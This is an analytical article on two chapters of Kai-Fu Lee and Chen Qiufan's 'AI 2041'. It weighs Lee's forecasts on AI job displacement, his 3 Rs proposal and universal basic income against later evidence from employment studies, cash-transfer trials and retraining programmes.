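# Kai-Fu Lee's "AI 2041" on Jobs and Post-Scarcity: "The Job Savior" and "Dreaming of Plenitude"

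## What are the two chapters, and how did Lee come to write them?

*AI 2041* (2021), by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan, is a collection of ten short stories about artificial intelligence, each followed by an essay. Chen, a Chinese novelist, wrote the stories, which are set around 2041. Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist and investor who once ran Google's business in China, wrote the essays. Most chapters focus on a technology, such as self-driving cars or deepfakes, but two are about the economy. "The Job Savior" deals with people who lose their jobs to machines, and "Dreaming of Plenitude", the last chapter, deals with a country where machines have made the basics of life nearly free.

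### The authors

Lee became known for his work on speech recognition. His 1988 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University described Sphinx, a system that could recognize continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. He then worked at Apple, founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and was president of Google China from 2005 to 2009. After that he started the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures and, in 2023, 01.AI, which builds large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

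Lee offers this career as a reason to trust his forecasts. In the book's introduction, he cites his forty years in AI and the $3 billion in technology investments he has managed. His career also gives him a stake in the outcome, because his firms gain when companies buy automation. His prediction that every company will have to automate is therefore also a sales argument. That doesn't make it wrong, and Lee spends a good part of both chapters on the damage automation could do, which someone only trying to sell it might have left out. But his stake is a reason to be careful with his claims about how fast the change will come and how well society can absorb it.

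Chen worked in technology for more than ten years, some of them as Lee's colleague at Google, before he began writing full time in 2017. His best-known novel is *Waste Tide* (2013), and he calls his approach "science fiction realism". As Hernandez recounts in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, Chen had already used an AI model to co-write "State of Trance", a story that won a Chinese literary competition in 2019. Lee had developed the model, which was trained on Chen's own writings.

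### How the book works

Lee first drew up what he calls a "technology map", in which he estimated when each technology would mature, how long it would take to gather the data for it, and how easily companies in various industries could turn it into a product. He also included likely obstacles, such as regulation. Chen then invented characters, settings and plots to fit the map. Lee calls the result "scientific fiction", and says he mostly extrapolated from existing technology and avoided guesses about fundamental breakthroughs.

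Lee writes in the introduction that the technologies in the stories have "a greater than 80-percent likelihood of coming to pass" by 2041, though he may overestimate or underestimate some. Robbins (2021) put the number of such innovations at over 70 in *Exploring Humanity’s Many Possible AI Futures*, a review for the magazine The World of Chinese.

Lee's 80 percent figure applies to each technology separately. If 70 technologies each have exactly an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, about 56 should do so and about 14 should not. If a story needs five of them, and the five succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five arrive on time is 0.8⁵, or roughly 33 percent. Lee's implied odds for such a story are higher, because he said "greater than" 80 percent and the technologies probably aren't independent (good computer vision helps robots, for instance). But those odds can't exceed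 the odds of the least likely technology in the story. Lee gives no percentage for the political choices in the stories, such as whether the United States would try a basic income and give it up, or whether Australia would adopt a new kind of currency.

ChatGPT appeared fourteen months after the book. In a foreword for the paperback, written in the summer of 2023, Lee admitted that even he had not known how explosive the change in AI would be.

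Both authors decided in advance that the stories would be hopeful. Lee thought that most people learn about AI from science fiction, from news reports that favour accidents and abuses, and from famous people who are experts in something else, and that this had turned the public against it. *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021), a piece for the Computer History Museum, reports that he also believes too much negativity could make bad outcomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chen wanted to avoid the stock story in which machines ruin everything, and to picture "a future that we would like to live in". Their aim is understandable, but because they set out to write hopeful stories, a good ending in one of them is little evidence that such an ending is likely.

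### The two chapters

Chen sets "The Job Savior" in San Francisco, where, according to the publisher, Penguin, a new industry called "job reallocation" has arisen. In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, written for the science fiction magazine Locus, Wolfe (2022) explains that the main character works for a company that helps displaced workers after an experiment with a guaranteed basic income has failed. The table of contents lists four topics for Lee's essay: job displacement by AI, universal basic income, what AI cannot do, and "3Rs as a solution to displacement". The 3 Rs are relearn (new skills), recalibrate (jobs redesigned around AI) and renaissance (more creative and caring work).

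"Dreaming of Plenitude" is set in and around Brisbane. Noema magazine printed Chen's story in English under the misspelled title *Dreaming Of Plentitude*. Keira, a 21-year-old Aboriginal woman, looks after Joanna, a retired marine ecologist with early Alzheimer's disease, in a country where energy costs almost nothing. A government programme called Project Jukurrpa pays for everyone's basic needs through a Basic Life Card and rewards community work like Keira's with a score called Moola. Lee's essay covers plenitude, new economic models, the future of money, and the singularity, which is the idea that machine intelligence will one day far surpass ours.

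In the 2024 paperback, the essay on jobs takes up about 13 pages and the one on plenitude about 18, so they are closer to sketches than to worked-out policies. Lee writes that the last four stories show "four possible variations" because the future is still open, so the America of one chapter and the Australia of the other may be alternative futures rather than parts of a single history.

*Job displacement* means the loss of existing jobs because machines do the work. It is a gross figure. If a warehouse replaces a hundred packers with robots and the robot maker hires a hundred technicians, displacement is a hundred and the net change in employment is zero, but packers who can't repair robots don't benefit from the new jobs.

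*Universal basic income*, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. In a passage excerpted in SF Magazine's *A New AI Social Contract*, Lee distinguishes it from a guaranteed minimum income, an "income floor" that only the poor would receive.

A *post-scarcity* economy, which Lee calls *plenitude*, is one in which basic goods and services cost almost nothing and work is optional. He expects cheap energy and robots that make, deliver and even design most products to bring it about. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, Lee (2021) predicts that manufactured goods will eventually cost only a little more than their materials. Some things remain scarce in Chen's fictional Australia, where patients still wait months or perhaps years for the best Alzheimer's treatment.

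The format makes it easy to mix up the two authors. A character's opinion or a fictional government's policy counts as Lee's only where he argues for it under his own name. Hernandez, for example, writes that Lee "goes on to suggest" the Basic Life Card and treats Moola as the authors' forecast of the money of the future. In the story, an invented Australian government creates both, and the heroine ends up campaigning to change the programme. The story doesn't establish whether Lee would want either of them. Sometimes he does endorse an idea from a story. In the 2023 foreword, he says that Hollywood's fear of AI actors calls for innovative thinking, "perhaps along the lines that we suggest" in "The Job Savior".

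### How reviewers received the book

According to the publisher, Penguin Random House, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and the Financial Times all named "AI 2041" a best book of the year. Reviewers tended to prefer the essays to the fiction. The reviewer at the blog Mal Warwick on Books found Lee's commentaries compelling but suspected that the stories lacked appeal because the authors had devised them to prove a series of points. Robbins called the fiction highly variable, with too much telling and too little showing, but thought the book largely worked as a primer on AI.

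Wolfe is the most useful critic on these two chapters. He thought "Dreaming of Plenitude" was one of the best stories in the book, entirely because of its characters. That credits Chen but doesn't assess the story's economics. Wolfe also observed that both authors seem sceptical of a guaranteed income. This matters for "The Job Savior" because they set it in a future where the policy has failed. Since that failure is a premise of the plot, it can't count as evidence about the effects of actual payments.

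Robbins objected that Lee's solutions start specific and then "veer to the fanciful", especially when Lee imagines a complete overhaul of finance. He also complained that the book has no corrupt or tyrannical rulers. This second complaint fits "Dreaming of Plenitude" fairly well, since Moola depends on wristbands that record what people say while they work, and a government runs the system.

Hernandez was hostile throughout. He read "The Job Savior" as a story in which a basic income leads to mass depression and drug addiction and is then replaced by fake jobs in a virtual world, an idea he called "chilling". He thought other writers could as easily have made these stories dystopias. He has a point, because the authors decided the stories would be hopeful before they chose the plots.

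### The argument of "AI Superpowers"

Lee had made much of the case three years earlier, in *AI Superpowers* (2018). The first half of that book is about the rivalry between China and the United States. He then says that who wins matters less than the "real AI crisis", in which automation wipes out whole categories of work in both countries.

Lee explained his reasoning in an interview, IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*. AI can learn a single, narrow task from data and then do it better than a person, and most jobs, in his view, consist of such tasks. He thought that about half of all jobs were in danger. Once a system is running, it costs little more than the server and the electricity, so competition will force companies to automate. Earlier technologies also destroyed jobs, but they spread over a century or more, which gave people time to invent new jobs.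 Lee said that with AI, people have about one generation.

Lee agreed that new jobs would make up for the lost ones given enough time, so he disagreed with the optimists mostly about speed.

He also thought that money alone would not solve the problem, because a job gives people meaning as well as pay. If the government only sent cheques to people who had lost their jobs, he predicted, some would retire happily and some would retrain, many of them for jobs that would vanish too. A large number would become depressed, and he warned of suicide and drug abuse. He gave no data for these predictions in the interview.

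Lee's conviction came partly from his own life. Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future* describes him as a proud workaholic who got up at 2 a.m. and again at 5 a.m. to answer email. In 1991 he was ready to leave his wife in labour to finish a presentation, but the baby came early and he did not have to choose. In 2013 he was diagnosed with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and concluded that his priorities had been "upside down". The cancer went into remission. He came to think that the belief that work is the meaning of life was left over from the Industrial Revolution, and that AI might help people give it up.

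Lee's story is moving, but it generalises badly because he was rich and chose to work less. A truck driver whose job disappears doesn't choose to stop working, and loses the wage as well.

His proposal, which he called a *social investment stipend*, tries to address both wages and meaning. It would pay "a decent government salary" to people who spend their time on activities that make society kinder and more creative. Care work, community service and education would qualify. The stipend would not be reserved for the poor, as a guaranteed minimum income would be. Its central feature is that, unlike a UBI, it requires people to do something in return. In a passage that a NetGalley reader quotes, Lee says the stipend would send a message that "it took efforts from people all across society" to get this far. In an interview that Towson University reposted, he said that he had many concerns about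 UBI but that some form of redistribution was inevitable.

Lee expected ordinary employers to need more people for caring work too. He imagined clinics where AI makes the diagnosis and a new kind of health worker, with four years of training, explains it and listens to the patient. He told the Asia Society audience that robots would not be suitable for old people: "They want other people." Chen seems to have had fun with this idea, since almost the first thing his elderly patient says about her new caregiver is that she doesn't understand why they can't just send a robot.

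The stipend changed in "AI 2041". In an article on the website of Sinovation Ventures, Lee put guaranteed subsistence first among five imperatives, ahead of creative jobs, and the Basic Life Card provides it in Chen's story. The stipend would have paid Keira a salary for her care work, but in the story she earns Moola, "not cash". Lee makes a similar change in his own summary of the book, also titled *AI 2041*, where he predicts a new class of jobs with social value but little or no economic value, such as volunteering in homes for the elderly, on telephone hotlines and in foster homes.

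## Which jobs did Lee expect AI to take, and was he right?

Lee opens the essay after "The Job Savior" in Lee and Chen (2021) by claiming that AI can do many tasks better than people "at essentially zero cost". He attributes this to AI's ability to detect very subtle patterns in huge amounts of data. In another passage, quoted in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, he says that deep learning (training layered networks of artificial neurons on examples) needs a lot of relevant data, a narrow subject and a definite goal to work well. Routine jobs tend to have all three, so he expected AI to take those first, especially at entry level.

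His example is loan underwriting, deciding who gets a loan. A human underwriter looks at a handful of facts, such as the applicant's income, net worth, home and job. An AI system could look at thousands within milliseconds, including public records, purchases, health records and the apps the applicant uses, and Lee expects it to judge the application far more accurately. Halfway through the example he switches from a loan to an insurance policy, but the reasoning is the same. He doesn't mention that American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is harder when the decision depends on thousands of variables.

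Routine office work is easy to automate because software can do it alone, whereas manual work also needs a robot. Lee still thought that warehouse pickers would be long gone by 2041, and that many construction workers would have lost their jobs to robots that build prefabricated parts. To him, how repetitive a job is matters more than whether it is blue-collar or white-collar. In PBS's *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* (2021), he said that many factory jobs need a dexterity that is very hard to replace, while laboratory technicians are easier to replace than people assume. He had invested in a company whose robot could run 120,000 COVID tests a day.

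### What Lee thought AI could not do

Lee said AI would probably still struggle with creativity, empathy and dexterity in 2041. He explained why in the *Kai-Fu Lee* episode of Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

By creativity he meant thinking strategically and analytically, connecting different fields, and having original ideas. He said AI couldn't do this because a person has to give it something to maximize, such as the minutes users spend on a website. By empathy he meant the sense of connection between people. AI feels nothing, so in his view it can't make anyone feel understood, and even a better AI would leave people uncomfortable in what he calls *human-touch services*, such as nursing. By dexterity he meant combining fine motor skills with problem-solving, particularly in unfamiliar places. He expected AI to "chip away" at dexterity, but not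 to master it within twenty years.

The three limits rested on Lee's belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people in every way, was far off. He wrote in the book that AGI would probably take "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning", and that the field had produced only one in over sixty years. At that rate, twenty years would produce about a third of a breakthrough. He made the same case against the singularity, which the essay on plenitude discusses. Its believers say that exponentially faster computers will produce exponentially smarter AI. In his own summary of the book, Lee answers that speed isn't enough, because researchers would also have to discover how to teach AI creativity, common sense and love. He gave a less technical reason in CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, broadcast in 2019,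 where he said AGI would not come within thirty years and possibly never, because he believed in "the sanctity of our soul".

Lee had a point about speed, but he treated each missing ability as if it needed its own discovery, and several arrived together. In *The Art of AI*, a 2020 Project Syndicate interview, he listed what AGI would still require, including natural-language understanding, learning across many domains, and learning from a small number of examples. Large language models now do all of these, largely because companies trained one kind of network, the transformer, with far more data and computing power. Google researchers had invented it in 2017, four years before the book came out. Lee told Gardels in *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades* that more data and computing power kept making AI better, but he thought AGI might never come unless researchers found another way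 to make AI smarter.

Lee's job forecast doesn't depend on AGI, since an AI that can only underwrite loans can still replace a loan underwriter. According to the reader's notes in Principus' *Kai-Fu Lee*, he says in the later foreword that AI can have a colossal economic impact without AGI. AI's limits matter more to his advice than to his forecast, because he told people to move into work he thought AI couldn't do.

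### Which limits have fallen

Lee's flat statement that AI "cannot create, conceptualize, or plan strategically" is no longer true, because AI has solved mathematical problems that nobody solves by routine. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

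Lee also said in his definition that AI can't choose its own goals. These examples don't contradict that, because mathematicians had posed both questions decades earlier. But this limit protects few jobs, since most employees work on problems that somebody else has given them.

Lee has changed his view of what AI can't do more than once. In August 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he said that AI has no "right brain", meaning intuitive and creative thinking, and that AI models could never have produced the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT. These examples can't test the claim, because people had invented all three before any AI model was good enough to try. On 2 December he went further, telling a Fortune conference that the work most at risk was "pretty much left brain things", according to Ganglani's *Kai-Fu Lee now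 thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (2026). His examples were analysis, brainstorming and strategy, along with "a lot of execution". This reverses his position in 2021, when he listed analysis and strategic thinking among the things AI could not do.

Empathy is a more complicated case because Lee treated three claims as one: that AI doesn't feel anything, that it can't make people feel understood, and that people won't accept it. The experiments don't settle whether AI feels anything, but they offer evidence on the other two claims. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht ran four experiments in which 556 people rated written replies to accounts of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of people, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew which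 replies came from AI. However, the raters were onlookers, not the people who needed comfort.

Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept empathy from AI in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. AI can therefore write replies that make people feel understood, but many people value the same words more if they believe a person took the trouble to write them.

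Lee has moved towards this position. Asked in 2024 about AI and human feeling, he said AI could fake it but people would not accept the fake for at least fifty years, according to Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*. He now sees AI as limited by what people want. His evidence for this is rather thin. He told Parsons' audience at the Computer History Museum about a robot in a home for the elderly whose most popular feature was the customer service button, because the residents wanted someone to talk to. But that robot came before chatbots that can keep up a conversation, so it's hard to know what the residents would do today.

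Lee's claim that AI would struggle with dexterity has held up best. He was too absolute when he wrote that AI can't deal with unfamiliar spaces. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that its robots could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Reliable household work is much harder. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the humanoid robot Neo in October 2025, a remote human operator controlled it throughout, and it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Robots have improved since, but Lee said in August 2026 that they were "not yet nearly as capable as AI models", and he recommended plumbing and air-conditioning repair because every building is different. He also gave assembly-line work as an example of where AI will win, although five years earlier he had stressed how hard many factory jobs are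 to automate.

### The job grid, then and now

Lee's essay sorts jobs by whether the work is routine or creative and whether it is social or asocial (done with little human contact). He expects AI to take over routine, asocial jobs. In routine but social jobs, people and AI share the work. In creative but asocial jobs, AI makes the person more productive, and in jobs that are both creative and social, "humans will shine". The blog post *Is Your Job AI-Proof?* by anayanapalli describes a fuller version with a separate chart for physical labour, which replaces creativity with dexterity and an unstructured environment.

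| Job | Lee's grid in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan underwriter | Routine and asocial: AI takes the whole job | The same, though a person may still approve difficult cases |
| Teacher | Routine but social: AI marks homework and runs drills, and the teacher becomes a mentor | AI can do more of the explaining and planning, but children still need an adult in charge |
| Scientist | Creative but asocial: AI speeds up the research | AI can do some of the creative work itself, above all in theory; experiments still need hands |
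| Executive | Creative and social: the safest kind of job | AI can do much of the analysis and planning; winning trust and answering for the results remain |

Whether a job requires creativity no longer separates safe jobs from exposed ones. The theoretical scientist's exposure to AI is now much closer to the underwriter's. Human contact still distinguishes safe jobs, because customers, parents and patients often want a person even where a machine could do the task.

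In a December 2026 interview, Lee also argued that companies will need people to be accountable for AI's work. He said AI has "a fatal flaw" because it can't answer for what it does, and unplugging it is no real punishment. Somebody therefore has to direct the AI workers and answer to the board and the shareholders, which Lee called "the most important job category in the company". This category probably won't employ many people, though. Lee imagined a company adding 10,000 AI workers. If each human supervisor answered for a hundred of them, the company would need a hundred supervisors.

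### The percentages

Lee is best known for his percentages, but their meaning changes from one interview to the next. In July 2017, he and a co-author predicted that AI would replace about half of all jobs, those that need "less than five seconds of thinking", according to Xing (2017), in *Shaping a smart world*. Asked whether AI would put more people out of work, he said it inevitably would. Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs Sooner* reported that he told CNBC that November it would happen within ten years. At a conference covered in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear*, he said that AI could do half of current job *tasks* in ten to fifteen years. This is a much weaker claim, because AI could do half the tasks in every job without being able to do any job alone.

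In "AI Superpowers", Lee wrote that AI would "technically" be able to replace 40 to 50 percent of American jobs within fifteen years. Sinovation Ventures' *A Global AI Expert Identifies the Skills You Need to Thrive* reports his caveat that a job AI can replace won't necessarily be replaced. He made the same distinction on CBS in 2019 when the interviewer repeated that technology would displace 40 percent of the world's jobs, replying, "I would say displaceable."

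| Date | Forecast | Jobs AI could do, or jobs lost? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Half of all jobs within ten years (Futurism) | Jobs lost |
| 2019 | About 40% of the world's jobs within fifteen years (CBS News) | Jobs AI could do |
| March 2024 | The 2017 forecast is "uncannily accurate" (Ma) | Unclear: the forecast was about lost jobs, but Lee cited no losses |
| 2 December 2026 | 40% is "a very conservative estimate" (Ganglani) | Unclear, but his reason is how fast AI has improved, which suggests jobs AI could do |

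In 2024 Lee defended his 2017 forecast by saying that after generative AI appeared, "everybody's on the bandwagon" about the pace. But that agreement doesn't show how many jobs had been lost. If the forecast was about lost jobs, it is almost certainly wrong, with less than a year left to run. It looks much better as a forecast of what AI could do, though that is hard to check without an agreed test of when AI can do a whole job.

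Lee's descriptions of his own investments also vary. In 2020 Project Syndicate's interviewer noted that, by Lee's account, only a few of his firm's roughly 40 AI investments would threaten jobs. In October 2021 Lee said that 80 percent of the firm's AI companies mainly offered to replace people.

### What has happened to employment so far

AI's effect on the American workforce as a whole is still too small to see. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reviewed the evidence in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in June. McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He also found no occupation in the Labor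 Department's database in which Claude handles every task. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring people about its product, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar result for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and saw almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own.

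Young workers seem to be doing worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The study allowed for shocks that hit a whole company, so a bad year at technology firms doesn't easily explain the result, but the study doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

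Both findings can be true. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, and official statistics classify unemployed people by their last occupation. A graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, so McCrory's comparison could miss much of the damage. The losses among young workers fit Lee's view that entry-level jobs go first, but they are far smaller than his percentages.

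It is also early by his own timetable. Lee told PBS that AI both destroys and creates jobs. He couldn't say for certain which would happen faster, but he said "the disruptions will come before the creations". A month later, he said he expected displacement to peak within five to fifteen years, or between 2026 and 2036. He expected unemployment to level off after 20 to 25 years, and many more interesting jobs to appear only after 30 to 40, in the 2050s or early 2060s. A worker who lost a job at 45 in the peak years could reach retirement before those jobs appeared.

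The McKinsey Global Institute is more optimistic about the total number of jobs. In a September 2026 report that Ganglani describes, it projects that the United States will gain about 41 million jobs by 2035 and lose about 36 million. But it also estimates that 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven displaced workers will move easily into a new job.

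## Would retraining or a basic income help displaced workers?

"The Job Savior" starts after a UBI has failed. In the story, companies turn to AI during the COVID pandemic and keep automating afterwards, until the layoffs lead to protests and unrest. The American government introduces a UBI, but repeals it after depression, addiction and crime spread among people who have an income but no work. Job reallocation companies then emerge to retrain laid-off workers and find them new jobs.

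Jennifer Greenwood is a trainee at one of these companies, Synchia. Her boss, Michael Saviour, teaches his staff that a layoff is a personal crisis as well as an economic one. Synchia works with employers that are cutting staff, uses AI to assess what the laid-off workers could do, and steers them towards new jobs. Landmark, a construction company, is about to replace thousands of workers with machines. According to the summary site PUPUWEB, Landmark enrols them for retraining as part of their settlement, but the new jobs are often menial or far from their families.

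The placement firm's customer is therefore the employer, Landmark, which wants the layoffs to go quietly. This gives the firm an incentive to promise more placements, whether or not the jobs are any good.

Synchia's rival, OmegaAlliance, promises every Landmark worker a job. It can do this because the jobs consist of virtual-reality tasks that feel real but have no purpose, which is why Hernandez called them fake. The work earns nothing, so somebody else has to fund the wages. In economic terms, the wages are a basic income paid on condition that people do pointless work. Lee asks in the book, in a passage that getAbstract quotes, whether new jobs will satisfy people's "desire to feel productive and useful". A fake job can satisfy that desire only while the worker believes the work is real.

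### The 3 Rs

Lee's own proposal, the 3 Rs, is much broader than a placement industry. He calls it part of a "gargantuan effort".

Lee's first proposal is *relearn*. He wants people in endangered jobs to be warned well in advance and encouraged to learn skills that AI lacks. Vocational schools would redesign their courses around jobs that are likely to last, and governments would subsidise those courses. He also wants companies to help, and cites Amazon's Career Choice programme, which he says pays up to $48,000 for an employee to earn a degree in a field such as aircraft mechanics, computer-aided design or nursing.

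Career Choice trains people while they still earn a wage, which is an advantage. But Lee's three examples are not equally strong today. Aircraft mechanics need dexterity and nursing needs human contact, the two limits of AI that have held up best, whereas computer-aided design is screen work of the kind AI now does increasingly well. Workers also lose a company benefit like this when they leave. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed 16,000 corporate job cuts, on top of 14,000 the previous October, though the company had said the earlier cuts were not about AI.

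*Recalibrate* means redesigning existing jobs so that AI does the routine part. In Lee's main example, a doctor relies on AI to find the best treatment and becomes a "compassionate caregiver" with more time for each patient. Lee also expects each profession to have its own AI tools, such as ones that propose new molecules to drug researchers or check facts for journalists.

Recalibrating jobs would make many of them more pleasant, but it may not save them. In the 2023 foreword, Lee writes that one person with AI could produce in an hour an advertising campaign that used to take ten people a week. That person keeps a recalibrated job, but the other nine need new work unless clients order many more campaigns. Doctors are a favourable example because patients would probably welcome more of their time.

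*Renaissance* is the vaguest of the three. Lee recalls that rich Italian cities and merchants paid for the original Renaissance, and he expects AI to give people the time and tools to follow their own talents. Ireland tried something similar on a small scale from 2022, paying 2,000 artists chosen by lottery €325 a week. They spent more time on their art than a control group did, but they were already artists, so the result is weak evidence of what a laid-off warehouse worker would do with the money.

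To make all this possible, Lee calls for a "new social contract" that would redefine the work ethic, what citizens are entitled to, and what companies owe. He says it will take "an astronomical amount of money" but doesn't estimate how much. He would borrow elements from around the world, including Scandinavian primary schools, Swiss craftsmanship, Canadian volunteering and Bhutan's "gross national happiness". The list is odd for this purpose because hardly anything on it was designed for adults who have just lost their jobs.

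### Lee's case against a basic income

In the same essay, Lee says governments should subsidise courses "rather than blindly pursue broad-brush economic measures", and gives UBI as an example. He doesn't develop the point there, but his earlier article *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income* argues that technology leaders imagine everyone else is like them. A successful entrepreneur might turn a modest income into a new company, but most displaced workers have outdated skills, live in regions that are already declining, and can't predict which professions will survive. Lee therefore thought they would spend the money on getting into another doomed job.

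In 2022 Lee sounded friendlier to universal basic income. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by the broadcasting site NAB Amplify, he said that people who lose their jobs need "not just a bunch of money" but a combination of subsistence (which could be some form of basic income), training and help finding a new beginning.

These statements agree on the main point, that money alone is not enough, though even the earlier article put guaranteed food, shelter and basic health care first among its recommendations. They disagree about training, because the book treats UBI as an alternative to it, while the interview allows UBI as part of a package that includes it. The interview's position makes more sense, because people who can't pay the rent will struggle to finish a course.

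Lee has also changed his mind about retraining. In "AI Superpowers", he discussed three Rs that were popular in Silicon Valley: reduce working hours, retrain workers and redistribute wealth. According to SF Magazine, he called them "technical fixes" and thought the first two could not solve the problem in the long run. Three years later, in "AI 2041", he made retraining the first of his own three Rs.

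### What happens when people get money without work

The story's UBI leads to despair and addiction. Real trials of cash payments have found nothing of the kind.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, ran one of the largest guaranteed income trials. From late 2020, it gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40 when they joined. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' leisure time increased more than their time on any other activity.

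These effects are real but small. Most recipients kept working, and OpenResearch reported less problem drinking among them, which is the opposite of what happens in the story. But the payments did less than optimists had hoped. Recipients didn't move into better jobs, and on average they didn't get significantly more education, though there were signs that the youngest did. This supports Lee's argument that cash alone won't make most people retrain.

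In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues (2024) similarly found that the same people's stress and mental health improved in the first year, but that the improvement had disappeared by the second.

Trials in Europe were slightly more encouraging:

| Trial | Who received the money | Effect on work | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people, €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in the second year than the control group | Higher life satisfaction, though fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey |
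| Germany, 2021–24 (results published in 2025) | 122 people living alone, €1,200 a month for three years | No cut in hours; they still worked about 40 a week | Higher life satisfaction and better mental health |

The Finnish trial is the most relevant to Lee's claim because its recipients had lost their jobs or had never had one. A 2018 change in unemployment benefit rules makes the employment result hard to interpret, but there was no sign that recipients became idle. The German trial was too small to rule out modest changes.

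All these trials were temporary, and people behave differently when they know the money will stop. Someone promised three years of payments would be foolish to give up a good career, but might do so if the payments were for life. Alaska offers some evidence on permanent payments because it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found no effect on total employment and a small rise in part-time work. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

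The trials also can't reproduce the situation that worries Lee. Recipients lived in ordinary economies where their neighbours had jobs and they could look for work themselves, whereas in "The Job Savior" whole occupations disappear at once. A trial with a thousand recipients can't show how a town would change if most of its adults stopped working, or what would happen to prices and taxes if everyone in the country received the payment.

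Better evidence supports Lee's broader claim that work gives people something money doesn't. Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had almost no chance of a regular job. Some received a weekly payment, some earned about the same amount for simple survey work, and a control group got neither. The workers felt much better than those who received only the cash, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

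This is evidence against the idea that a cheque can fully replace a job. It also weakens the story's criticism of OmegaAlliance, because the researchers had created these jobs for the experiment and they still did people good. Unlike OmegaAlliance's pretend workers, though, the refugees were collecting information somebody wanted. Useful jobs that a government or charity pays for might therefore work where pretend ones would not, which was the idea behind Lee's social investment stipend.

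People also say they would rather have jobs than a basic income, according to a global survey reported in TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026). But "The Job Savior" doesn't clearly separate the effects of losing a job from those of receiving a basic income. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. Those men had also lost much of their income. Lee is right to fear the harm mass layoffs do, but the basic income trials give no reason to think that paying displaced workers would make it worse.

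### Does retraining work?

Retraining has had mixed results in America, and they vary greatly by programme. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz, Burkander and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the main federal programmes for job seekers. The researchers randomly assigned people in 28 areas to three groups. One got only basic services, such as job listings, the second also got personal help from staff, and the third got both plus the chance of funding for training. Personal help raised earnings. Access to training funds added no measurable gain within 30 months, although that is a short time to judge a course that may last a year or two.

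Programmes that train people for particular industries do better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found earnings gains of roughly 12 to 34 percent. These programmes work with local employers and screen applicants for motivation and basic skills. The screening probably helps the programmes succeed, but it also excludes many of the people Lee is worried about.

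*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) examines workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Government investigators decide whether a group of workers qualifies for help, and some are more lenient than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get it. Those who got help, usually retraining, earned about $50,000 more over ten years. But their annual advantage shrank every year and was gone by the end of the decade, which suggests that new skills lose value even without a sudden advance in AI.

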